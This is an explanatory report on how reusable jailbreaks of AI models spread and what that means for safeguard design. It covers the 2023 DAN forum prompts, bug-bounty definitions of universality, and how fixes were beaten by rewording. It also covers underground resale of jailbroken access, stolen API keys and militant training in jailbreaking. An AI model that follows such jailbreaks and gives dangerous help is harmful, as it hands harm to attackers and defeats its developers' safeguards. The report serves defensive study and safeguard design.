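# How Reusable Jailbreaks Spread and What That Means for Safeguard Design

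## What makes a jailbreak reusable, and why reuse matters

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. For example, companies train large language models to refuse questions about making a chemical weapon. Many jailbreaks work only once, on one request. Others work on many harmful requests or on several companies' models, and people can copy, teach and sell them. How a company should design its safeguards depends a good deal on which kind it expects to face.

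### The layers on a deployed model

A model that people reach through a website or a programming interface has several layers of protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build such models, describes the common ones. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model knows less, and they can train the model to refuse harmful requests. They run detection systems on what users type and what the model writes back. Many of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they score as harmful. Developers also control access, for instance by verifying users before opening a sensitive capability to them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adds monitoring after the fact. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also includes maintenance safeguards, which keep the other layers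 effective as new attacks appear.

These layers can fail separately. A prompt may get past the refusal training but produce an answer that a classifier flags, or it may get past both and produce an answer too vague to help anyone. Careful testers therefore check what the answer contains. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of several companies' models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a success only if the answer complies, addresses the original request and contains at least half of the harmful details on a prepared checklist. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper, scores each answer against what a model without safeguards would have given.

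Without a standard like this, people argue about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. One difficulty is that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) therefore calls a jailbreak "minor" if it gets past the classifier but reaches only material inside that margin.

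All this applies to models that a company hosts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its users can remove the safeguards altogether.

### Breadth, reach and ease of copying

People use "reusable" for three properties that need not go together.

A jailbreak's breadth is the range of harmful requests it unblocks. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe because, unlike a one-off toxic reply, it helps someone whose project takes many exchanges with the model.

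A jailbreak's reach is the range of models it works on. A transferable jailbreak also works on models other than the one it was found on. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats attacks that are both widely effective and transferable as the most worrying, and weaknesses specific to one model as easier to fix.

A jailbreak is easy to copy if the second user needs to know little to use it. A draft severity scale from Anthropic separates how easily an attacker can obtain a technique from how much skill it then takes to turn it into a working attack. A broad technique can still be hard to copy. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model in February 2025, one entrant got answers to all eight set questions, but the company called the method only borderline universal, partly because the entrant had to rework it for some of the questions. Other jailbreaks are prompts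 that anyone can paste but that soon stop working. Timm and colleagues expected little from verbatim public prompts, since companies patch the ones that circulate widely. They mostly took the underlying mechanism from public sources and wrote new prompts around it. The reusable part of a jailbreak is therefore often the idea, which takes some skill to apply.

The pairing of breadth with reach dates from 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

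It is less obvious why a technique should also work on a model that another company trained separately. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) links this to how models represent text internally. A model turns every prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts that it handles alike get similar lists. The researchers gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open-weight models from three families and measured how much each pair of models agreed on which prompts have similar lists. They also ran 10,329 known adversarial prompts on every model and collected ten answers to each. A jailbreak was more likely to work on a second model if it was stronger on the first and if the two models had more similar representations. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones, so similarity cannot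 fully explain it.

The experiment used open-weight models directly, without the classifiers that surround a hosted service. Its results help explain why refusal training has the same weaknesses at different companies, but they don't show whether different companies' classifiers also miss the same attacks.

### What counts as universal

The word "universal" has no single definition. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the field has no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across companies.

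Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on "the vast majority of queries" in a domain and yields detailed, specific information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, changes this to "a majority", which, read literally, includes a technique that fails on almost half of those queries. Neither paper's phrase gives a percentage, so testers have to choose one.

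Much of the testing takes place in bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks required detailed answers to all ten set questions (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). OpenAI also set ten questions, and asked for a single prompt that would get them all answered from a clean chat without setting off moderation (*GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). It later cut the number to five (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). FAR.AI uses 72 requests per domain and counts a jailbreak as successful if it works on more than three quarters of them. Its plain-language account, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls this kind of jailbreak a "reusable key".

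The table below shows how much these choices matter for an imaginary technique that has a 75% chance of working on any given request, independently of the others. The last column gives the chance that the technique would qualify as universal, calculated from that assumption rather than measured in tests.

| Test | Requests | Needed to count as universal | Chance for a 75% technique |
|---|---|---|---|
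| Anthropic, first bounty | 10 | All ten | 6% |
| Anthropic, public demo, February 2025 | 8 | All eight | 10% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 10 | All ten, one prompt | 6% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 5 | All five, one prompt | 24% |
| Timm and colleagues (FAR.AI) | 72 per domain | Three quarters | About half |

"No universal jailbreak found" can describe quite different results. If the test required a jailbreak to answer all ten requests, a technique may still have answered nine. When FAR.AI reports this finding, it means that no technique in the trial scored much above 54 out of 72. The all-or-nothing rule is stricter still because requests differ in difficulty. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. A company can therefore pass such a test with one very well-defended question, even if the other nine are poorly defended.

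The result also depends on how much detail an answer must contain. Sharma and colleagues judged the same bounty reports by two standards. Nine reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed half the detail of an unguarded model's, but none succeeded on more than five when it needed similar detail. It also matters whether a single technique worked on every question. Four participants in the February 2025 demo cleared all eight questions, but Anthropic ruled that only one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

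When testers find no jailbreak, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched. Cunningham and colleagues report that bounty participants never fully broke one of their systems, but add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, reports that no tester had found a jailbreak able to bypass the model's safeguards "very broadly", but does not quantify the phrase. To judge such a claim, a reader would want to know how many requests the testers used, what share had to succeed, how detailed the answers had to be, and who the testers were.

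### What reuse saves an attacker

As a hypothetical example, suppose a harmful project needs 20 answers that a model would refuse to give. If each answer needs its own jailbreak, and each jailbreak takes 10 hours to find, the attacker needs 200 hours. Now suppose a single jailbreak works for all 20 answers and takes 40 hours to find. That is four times as long as it takes to find one of the narrow jailbreaks, but it reduces the attacker's total time to a fifth.

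A technique that isn't universal can still save the attacker most of that time. If the 40-hour technique works on 15 of the 20 requests, and the attacker spends 10 hours each on separate jailbreaks for the other five, the total is 90 hours. This is an argument for FAR.AI's lower threshold, because a technique doesn't have to work on ten out of ten requests to be useful to an attacker.

A second attacker who receives the 40-hour technique spends almost no time developing a jailbreak, whereas receiving one of the narrow jailbreaks saves only 10 hours out of 200. Someone could share all 20 narrow jailbreaks as a bundle, but the defender would then have 20 separate chances to block part of it, and an attacker with a different project would need different answers.

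In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues build this kind of reasoning into a formal argument. Their hypothetical developer uses red teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break the system, to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses the estimate to model the resulting risk. Sharma and colleagues offer a simpler model in which a project succeeds only if every step does. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. An attacker facing their safeguards gets the full answer in 60% of steps and the half answer in the rest, for an average success rate of 77% per step. The attacker would complete a 20-step project about 36% of the time without the safeguards (0.95 to the power of 20) and about 0.5% of the time with them.

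A modest loss per step produces that large drop, but the calculation relies on generous simplifications. It treats each step as independent, whereas real steps depend on each other, and a novice who gets a bad answer can ask again, as the paper concedes. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, because a technique that gave full detail on every step would put the attacker back at 36%.

OpenAI's rewards reflect the same difference. For GPT-5, the company offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions and $10,000 for doing so with several prompts. By July 2026, it had raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

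Some harms take fewer than 20 answers, though. In cybersecurity, a single output may be enough if it reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, and Anthropic's draft scale allows a higher rating in that case even for a narrow or unreliable technique. The scale also includes capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. A broad jailbreak has little value if it yields only what is freely available from other models. Breadth is most worrying when people who lack expertise attempt long projects, and it matters less as the number of answers an attacker needs approaches one.

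### Closing techniques or keeping them narrow

A company that learns of a jailbreak can patch the specific prompt or the whole family of related techniques. A single-prompt patch blocks one known prompt or wording, so a user may get past it by keeping the mechanism and rewriting the text. A family-level patch, built from a few examples of the family, should survive rewording better, but it can also block more harmless requests (false positives). Even the classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 against one reported technique flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Both kinds of patch come only after someone has found the technique and the company has heard about it.

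Breaking universality means designing safeguards so that any technique that succeeds works on only a few requests. In the invented example, this raises the attacker's time from 40 hours back towards 200. Anthropic similarly said it aimed for jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be either narrow or very expensive to produce, with monitoring to catch the attacks that succeed. Narrow jailbreaks remain, and someone still has to decide which ones to block.

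Companies will want to make sure that no single jailbreak technique works broadly and also to patch each technique as it appears. Staff time is limited and users will put up with only so many false positives, so the order matters. Patching first looks reasonable if a new jailbreak stays with a few people until the fix arrives. If it reaches thousands of users within days, the company needs to have already limited how broadly any one technique works.

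## How jailbreak prompts moved through forums and prompt-sharing sites

People have posted jailbreaks publicly since ChatGPT came out, so researchers can partly measure how far and how fast they spread. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study to do this. It covers December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to December 2023. The title comes from an early prompt, DAN for short, which asked ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules.

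### Collecting and grouping the prompts

The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites, and two existing datasets. Discord is a chat service divided into servers that people join through an invitation link. The researchers found servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 results with the most members, so they saw the most visible part of a semi-private platform.

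The researchers first looked for jailbreaks using the tags that users of these sites add to their posts, such as "Jailbreak", then extracted the prompts and checked them by hand. To test the labels, three people independently classified 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. The final collection held 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 (9%) were jailbreaks. Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak.

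Many of the 1,405 prompts were near copies of each other. For every pair, Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into the other, converted the count into a similarity score and linked the two if the score passed 0.5. Only about one pair in 200 was linked. They then used an algorithm that detects densely linked clusters to sort the prompts into 131 groups, which they call "communities", although the members are prompts, not people.

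This method groups together copies and lightly edited versions of a prompt. It would separate two prompts that applied the same idea in different words, so the 131 groups probably contain fewer than 131 ideas. The lifespans below are also for specific wordings, and the technique behind a wording may have lasted longer.

### How far and how fast they spread

Most jailbreaks did not spread far. About nine in ten groups of jailbreak prompts had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups averaged two sources, two accounts and 42 days of activity. The eleven larger groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and adapt the prompts that work, while the others soon disappear.

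The original DAN prompt and its close variants were the earliest large group of jailbreak prompts. The first appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023. Variants reached other forums and Discord servers about a month later, and the last one dates from October. Prompts usually began on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites last, 23 days later on average.

One group of prompts spread much more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The delay seems to have been deliberate, because the researchers found comments on Discord asking members not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The group last appeared in the data 159 days after it was first seen, about two and a half weeks after it reached Reddit. Perhaps exposure caused it to disappear, but we can't tell from a single case.

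The 23-day average also leaves out prompts that never surfaced, because a jailbreak that members of a closed server kept to themselves has no lag to measure. The true average time between a technique's first use and its public appearance is therefore probably longer.

In September 2023, websites replaced Reddit and Discord as the main place for sharing jailbreak prompts. Reddit and Discord had supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's prompts until August, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to prompt-aggregation sites, where users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made service, while people used Reddit and Discord more for promotion. Packaging makes reuse easier because the next user doesn't need to know how the prompt works or even where to paste it.

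The shift may be narrower than it looks. Two of the three websites contributed no prompts dated after June 2023, one of them because it had stopped updating. All the later website prompts therefore came from FlowGPT, which was also the largest source of jailbreaks, with 405. Three or four months of growth at one popular site is weaker evidence of a general change in habits than growth across several sites would be.

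Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 posted only one. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Together they posted about 250 prompts, or 18% of the total, if no prompt is counted twice. The busiest account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

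For a company deciding how to patch, those 28 accounts matter more than the 632. A person who posts one prompt and leaves won't respond to a fix, while someone who has spent months on the problem will probably revise the prompt and post it again. Prompt lengths offer some evidence of this revision. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts, and they were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates to ChatGPT. People may have been adding text to get past new defences. If so, the extra text did little to help, since the researchers found no statistically significant link between a prompt's length and its success.

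### What the prompts did to the models of 2023

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues chose 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time, from malware and fraud to legal advice and political lobbying. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each kind, and the researchers reviewed them. They then took five prompts from each of the eleven large groups: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They tried every prompt with every question five times, making 107,250 attempts in total. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question, not if it just described the topic in general terms.

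GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak from one of the large groups, it answered 69% on average, and with the best one, 99.8%. Five prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days.

The best prompts also worked on other models. People wrote nearly all of them for ChatGPT, but the most effective one succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 97% on ChatGLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

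The 13 kinds of request differ so much that the averages should be read with care. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions on political lobbying but only 5% of those on illegal activity. The illegal-activity questions are therefore a better test of a jailbreak. On those, the average prompt raised the success rate to 52% and the best one raised it to 100%. On PaLM 2, the average prompt raised the overall rate only from 53% to 56%. A typical prompt from these forums was thus much less reusable than the best ones.

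Popularity was a rough guide to how well a prompt worked. Of the 55 prompts from the large groups, 15 (27%) succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups, and 16 (12%) passed the same threshold. A company that collected only widely discussed jailbreaks would have missed these 16, eight of which came from Discord.

These success rates are all for 2023 models and are out of date. By December 2025, according to Davies, the time expert testers needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although they still broke every system they tried. FAR.AI tested four models in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The 2023 findings on how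 prompts spread may have aged better, since they depend more on people than on any particular model.

### After an update, and after rewording

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of questions that each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Smaller groups, average | Smaller groups, best prompt |
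|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The June update made almost no difference, but in November, 71% of the prompts from the large groups fell below a 10% success rate. By then, the model was more likely to answer a plain question than the same question with an old jailbreak attached. It even refused to add one and one when one of the failed prompts was attached. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that detected the jailbreak text itself, whatever the request.

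These dates allow a rough comparison of how quickly jailbreaks spread and how quickly they were patched. The first DAN prompt had been public for 156 days when the June version came out and 302 days when the November version did. Counted from that first appearance, the fix took between five and ten months, while a prompt typically took about three weeks to get from a forum to the websites. The comparison covers only the versions that software developers could select, and OpenAI may have changed the ChatGPT website on a different schedule. Even so, the gap is wide enough to show that the popular jailbreaks in 2023 had finished spreading long before this fix arrived.

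The November safeguard was also fragile. When the researchers changed 1%, 5% and 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the top success rate rose from 48% to 52%, 78% and 86% respectively. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat the original prompt's score. This is what one would expect if the safeguard was close to a patch for a single prompt. Detectors trained on old prompts also struggle as the prompts change.

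But the average reworded prompt recovered much less. The best method of rewording raised the average success rate from 10% to 39%, still slightly below the 42% of requests that the model answered with no jailbreak. Across all 13 kinds of request, someone who picked an old prompt at random and reworded it would, on average, have gained nothing by using it. The update had removed most of the value of the public prompts, and those who could still benefit were people who could tell which prompts were worth rewording.

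Three of the little-known prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November without rewording. Two came from Discord and one from FlowGPT. OpenAI may have based its safeguard on the most widely shared jailbreaks, which would explain why some obscure ones still worked. The researchers could see only the model's answers, so they couldn't confirm this.

Adding a separate filter helped less than the November update did. The researchers tested the March version with each of three filters available at the time, which lowered the average success rate by nine, three and two percentage points. However, OpenAI's moderation filter, the best of the three, cut the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43 points.

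### The public communities in 2026

More recent evidence comes largely from companies that sell monitoring of such forums and have some interest in describing the problem as large and growing. Ryan Aliapoulios is a researcher at one of them, Open Measures, which tracks fringe platforms. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, he said jailbreaking was once a niche hobby, but people now use different platforms for different stages of the work. By his account, they discover techniques on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging service Telegram. They also advertise on X, often with links to Discord, though he called this last point "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

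Discord had a similar role in 2023, when the most active account operated there and the group of prompts that stayed hidden longest began there. The prompt-sharing websites, which Shen and colleagues expected to take over, are not among the main platforms in IT Brew's account. That may be because Open Measures concentrates on fringe platforms and is less likely to study mainstream websites.

The material people share has changed too. Stevens recalls in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that early prompts were mostly unverified and often failed. Between July 2025 and July 2026, researchers at Bitsight, a security company, found jailbreak activity on forums, Telegram and the code-sharing site GitHub, and in direct messages. They saw users moving from fixed prompts to more elaborate methods. If this shift is typical, a count of matching texts like the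 one from 2023 would now miss more of the activity, because two people can share a method without posting the same words.

Some groups share chatbots' answers as well as prompts. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found "sovereign citizens", people who deny that the state's laws bind them, exchanging prompts and links to whole chatbot conversations and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Much of this was an attempt to get legal advice that suited their views, and may not have involved jailbreaks. But anyone who opens a link to a jailbroken conversation can read the answers without having to get past the safeguards.

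### Posting and use

The Russian security company BI.ZONE reported in *Dark AI* (2026) that, of more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites, over 77% concerned ways around the restrictions on public models. At least seven criminal forums now have threads devoted to AI-powered attacks, which came up only in scattered posts before 2025.

Such a figure measures what people talk about and is consistent with either widespread success or widespread failure, since people whose jailbreaks keep breaking have more reason to ask for new ones. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of AI adoption in a database of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found little disruption. Most adopters used ordinary commercial products, and less skilled criminals got more from ready-made scripts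 than from AI coding tools. The safeguards seemed to be having a real effect. Hughes and colleagues also think that people overstate how much jailbroken models help teach hacking, because newcomers value the company and standing they gain by learning from other hackers.

A summary of the same research, Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime*, adds that most jailbreak techniques worked only briefly. The DAN prompts, by contrast, stayed in circulation for nine months. Companies may well have become faster at blocking public jailbreaks since 2023, but the two studies looked at different forums and timed the fixes differently. Hughes and colleagues also studied only the ordinary cybercrime underground, not states or serious organised crime groups, which have more money and skill and less reason to post.

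A forum post claiming a jailbreak doesn't prove that the jailbreak works. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) describes dark-web discussion of alleged jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. One forum user was posting about the model the next day. Sellers and hackers gain customers or reputation from being first, and readers often have no way to check their claims.

Raw post counts can mislead even more, because a single seller can post one advert thousands of times. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* counted 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in one October, up from 6.3 million the month before, but the number of buyers is unlikely to have doubled in that time. Signal came second with about 27,000 posts, but it is a private messaging service, so outsiders can't see most of what people write there.

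Shen and colleagues' data have the same limit. They record who posted each prompt and when, but not how many people copied it or what those people then asked the model. A prompt that appears once in the collection could have had ten thousand users or none.

### Teaching behind closed doors

The best public account of private sharing concerns Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria. In 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a field study by Antonia Juelich, who held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said foreign operatives held repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. One session was attended by 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and taught commanders how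 to prompt and jailbreak AI models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says some of the training was online. Former members of the rival faction also reported receiving training, through other jihadist contacts.

Both factions then set up units to use the tools. HSToday reports that these units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions to commanders or to the unit. Leaders wanted to keep oversight, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). When a model refused a request about weapons or attack planning, trained users tried to get around the refusal or asked the foreign trainers for help. If a company blocked an account, they switched to another.

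The interviews do not show how much the jailbreaks themselves contributed. They are recollections by people who have left the group, without records of the conversations, so they do not establish which techniques worked on which models or how broadly. Some of the requests were for general information that a model might have given anyway. Juelich did not measure the capability gain and does not argue that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. In a passage that ADF Magazine quotes, Juelich writes that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards", a more limited claim than some of the headlines. The study also did not test whether the same methods would work on the latest models.

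Many jailbreaks take skill to adapt, which limits who can reuse them on public forums. A trainer who answers follow-up questions removes much of this limit, and with a specialist unit, only a few people have to learn. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in an interview in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the militants had "institutionalised" their use of AI.

All of this can happen without leaving a trace on a public forum. Even if a company patches a jailbreak within a day of the first report there, people may already have used it for years. Monitoring accounts for repeated refusals and suspicious requests would give the company a better chance of noticing the users than of noticing the jailbreak. A jailbreak that works on most requests is also easier to pass on, because trainers can teach it in a single session.

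## Paid services: resold jailbroken access and models sold without safeguards

People who have no one to train them and don't want to adapt forum prompts themselves can pay someone else to do the work. Some sellers resell access to a commercial model, such as Claude or Grok, together with a jailbreak. Others sell access to a model without safeguards, usually an altered open-weight model. Their adverts look alike because both groups promise answers without refusals, and sellers of jailbroken access often claim to be selling a model without safeguards.

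If a reseller is selling jailbroken access to a company's own model, the company can block the jailbreak or close the account behind it, and the reseller then has to find a replacement. The company can't do either if the service runs an open-weight model on somebody else's computer.

### Prices and revenue in 2023

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of these services in *Malla* (short for "malicious LLM applications"). They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023, and found 25 that advertised such services. Those 25 came from 11 sellers and covered 14 services.

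Eight of the 14 services charged a monthly subscription, from about $65 to $199. Two charged by the message (ten cents at one, under two cents at the other), two charged a single payment of $10 or $150, and two accepted a forum's own tokens. The AI services were cheap compared with a conventional piece of malware on an underground forum, which cost $399. Services that relied on jailbreak prompts were often cheaper than those that used altered models.

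The researchers also obtained nine of the services, seven of them by paying. Three others, including the best known, WormGPT, took their payment but never provided access. Of the nine, three used jailbreak prompts and five ran on models that the researchers counted as uncensored, including some older OpenAI models. The remaining service, BadGPT, cost $120 a month and ran on GPT-3.5, which the researchers list as an ordinary censored model.

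WormGPT is the only service whose income the researchers could estimate, because its sellers used two dedicated cryptocurrency addresses and blockchain payments are public. Between July 20 and September 12, 2023, the addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325, or roughly $16,000 a month. The average payment was about $337, around three times the monthly price, so some buyers probably paid for longer subscriptions. At most 84 customers paid this way, including the researchers, who received nothing in return. The total therefore reflects what people were willing to pay for the promise of an unrestricted model, and is weak evidence of how many people used one.

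By March 2024, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained were still accessible. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they depended on, and two because their websites had shut down. But 24 of the 25 adverts were still up, so counting adverts would have made the market look almost intact.

All three services that used jailbreak prompts were among those still accessible, which means only that customers could reach them. A service can stay open after its jailbreak stops working, and OpenAI's November 2023 update had by then made most of the popular forum prompts useless on GPT-3.5.

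Buyers also had free alternatives. On Poe and FlowGPT, two sites that host user-made chatbots, Lin and colleagues found 198 publicly accessible projects that could produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. The FlowGPT projects had an average usage count of about 10,600, compared with about 3,800 for 100 popular projects of other kinds. Paid services were probably the smaller part of the activity even then.

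### Storm-2139 and the use of stolen accounts

The most detailed public account of a reselling operation comes from a civil case. Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. In late July 2024, it discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys, the codes that identify a paying account, to make prohibited images. According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), thieves had stolen the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but Microsoft did not know exactly how they got all of them. Businesses sometimes accidentally publish keys in their code, where others can search for them.

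Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into three groups. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price, with detailed instructions. Users then made images with the tools, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The complaint alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. It also describes software with a simple interface that let people use the stolen keys without writing code.

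Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) reports that the court unsealed the case in mid-January. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. This account rests on Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings.

The court also allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network relied on. Members began blaming each other, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also sent the lawyers several emails to shift the blame. In one, the sender claimed that a single proxy, the software that passed customers' requests on to the model, had more than 3,500 users. The number is weak evidence because the sender may have been trying to shift the blame. The reaction shows only that this group was alarmed,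 though Microsoft cites it as proof that legal action deters people.

The stolen keys gave the network access to the model and left their rightful owners with the bill and the suspicion, but getting past the content filters took further work. The complaint describes seven users and says that three of them did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Those three may simply have wanted a model that somebody else was paying for, so a count of such a service's customers could overstate the demand for jailbreaks.

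This trade continued in 2026. *Weaponized AI* (Trellix, 2026), a security company's review of criminal forums and channels, describes an automated buyer that purchased stolen Claude sessions at prices that depended on the subscription and its remaining allowance. Antipov (2026) gives a detailed account of the review in Russian in *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия*. Anyone using such a session looks to Anthropic like the legitimate customer. This weakens account monitoring in particular, because the account's history belongs to someone innocent.

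### Trim's move from tutorial to product

In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026), of the security company Cato Networks, describes a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim, who on March 13, 2026 posted a free guide to six ways of jailbreaking Claude Opus. Trim also named other models to try when Claude refused, said that renting a server for an uncensored open-weight model cost $3 an hour, and mentioned grey-market Claude keys at $4. Trim was new to the forum and presented the guide as a way to earn trust. At least one member replied in technical detail and confirmed that the methods worked.

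A hundred days later, on June 21, Trim returned with a product that scans websites for security weaknesses and writes a report. By Trim's account, Claude Opus 4.8 handles the most serious weaknesses and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, writes up how to exploit them. The product also runs fourteen conventional scanning tools alongside the two models. Trim also said that Claude's instructions came from a leaked Fable 5 configuration. Fable 5 had been out for 12 days, and its fame would help sell the product even if the claim were false.

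Maor calls the platform "commercially deployed", but Trim was offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for partners to help make money from it, which suggests that Trim was still looking for customers. It is also hard to tell how much the jailbroken model contributes, since the conventional tools can find many weaknesses without it.

Trim first gave the jailbreaks away, then tried to charge for the software built around them. Anthropic could have read the guide on the day it appeared, and patching all six methods would have forced Trim to find new ones before June. But Trim had already listed replacements for Claude, and one of the two models in the finished product was open-weight, so a patch would have removed the better component and left the rest.

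### Kriminal and the claim to own a model

Kriminal is a subscription chatbot sold openly on the ordinary web. It has a free tier and four paid tiers, from $12.99 to $99 a month, and also charges ten cents a message, the same as one of the services in the 2023 study. Its advert claims it is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, concludes in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* that it is one.

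The researchers read the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. It listed the suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators top up their credit, and listed Grok as the main model for all chats. When the researchers asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered Grok 4. The code is stronger evidence than this answer because, as ThreatDown concedes, a seller can program a chatbot to give any answer. The code also lists Claude for long documents, but it doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to Claude, and the chatbot's answer about Grok doesn't confirm that Kriminal uses it.

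Kriminal gets other models through OpenRouter, a legitimate company that gives customers access to many firms' models through one connection. In October, *ThreatDown ties criminal AI storefronts to OpenRouter* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that DadGPT and a current WormGPT also showed signs of using OpenRouter. The evidence for these two is thinner. DadGPT's website settings permitted a connection to OpenRouter, and WormGPT's administration panel could check an OpenRouter balance.

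ThreatDown found that Kriminal attached the same jailbreak prompt to every request, whether it went to Grok or to another company's model. A jailbreak that works on several models is valuable to a seller because, if one company's model starts refusing, the operator can send requests to another without developing a new jailbreak. ThreatDown did not measure how often the prompt succeeded on each model, so it may transfer poorly between them.

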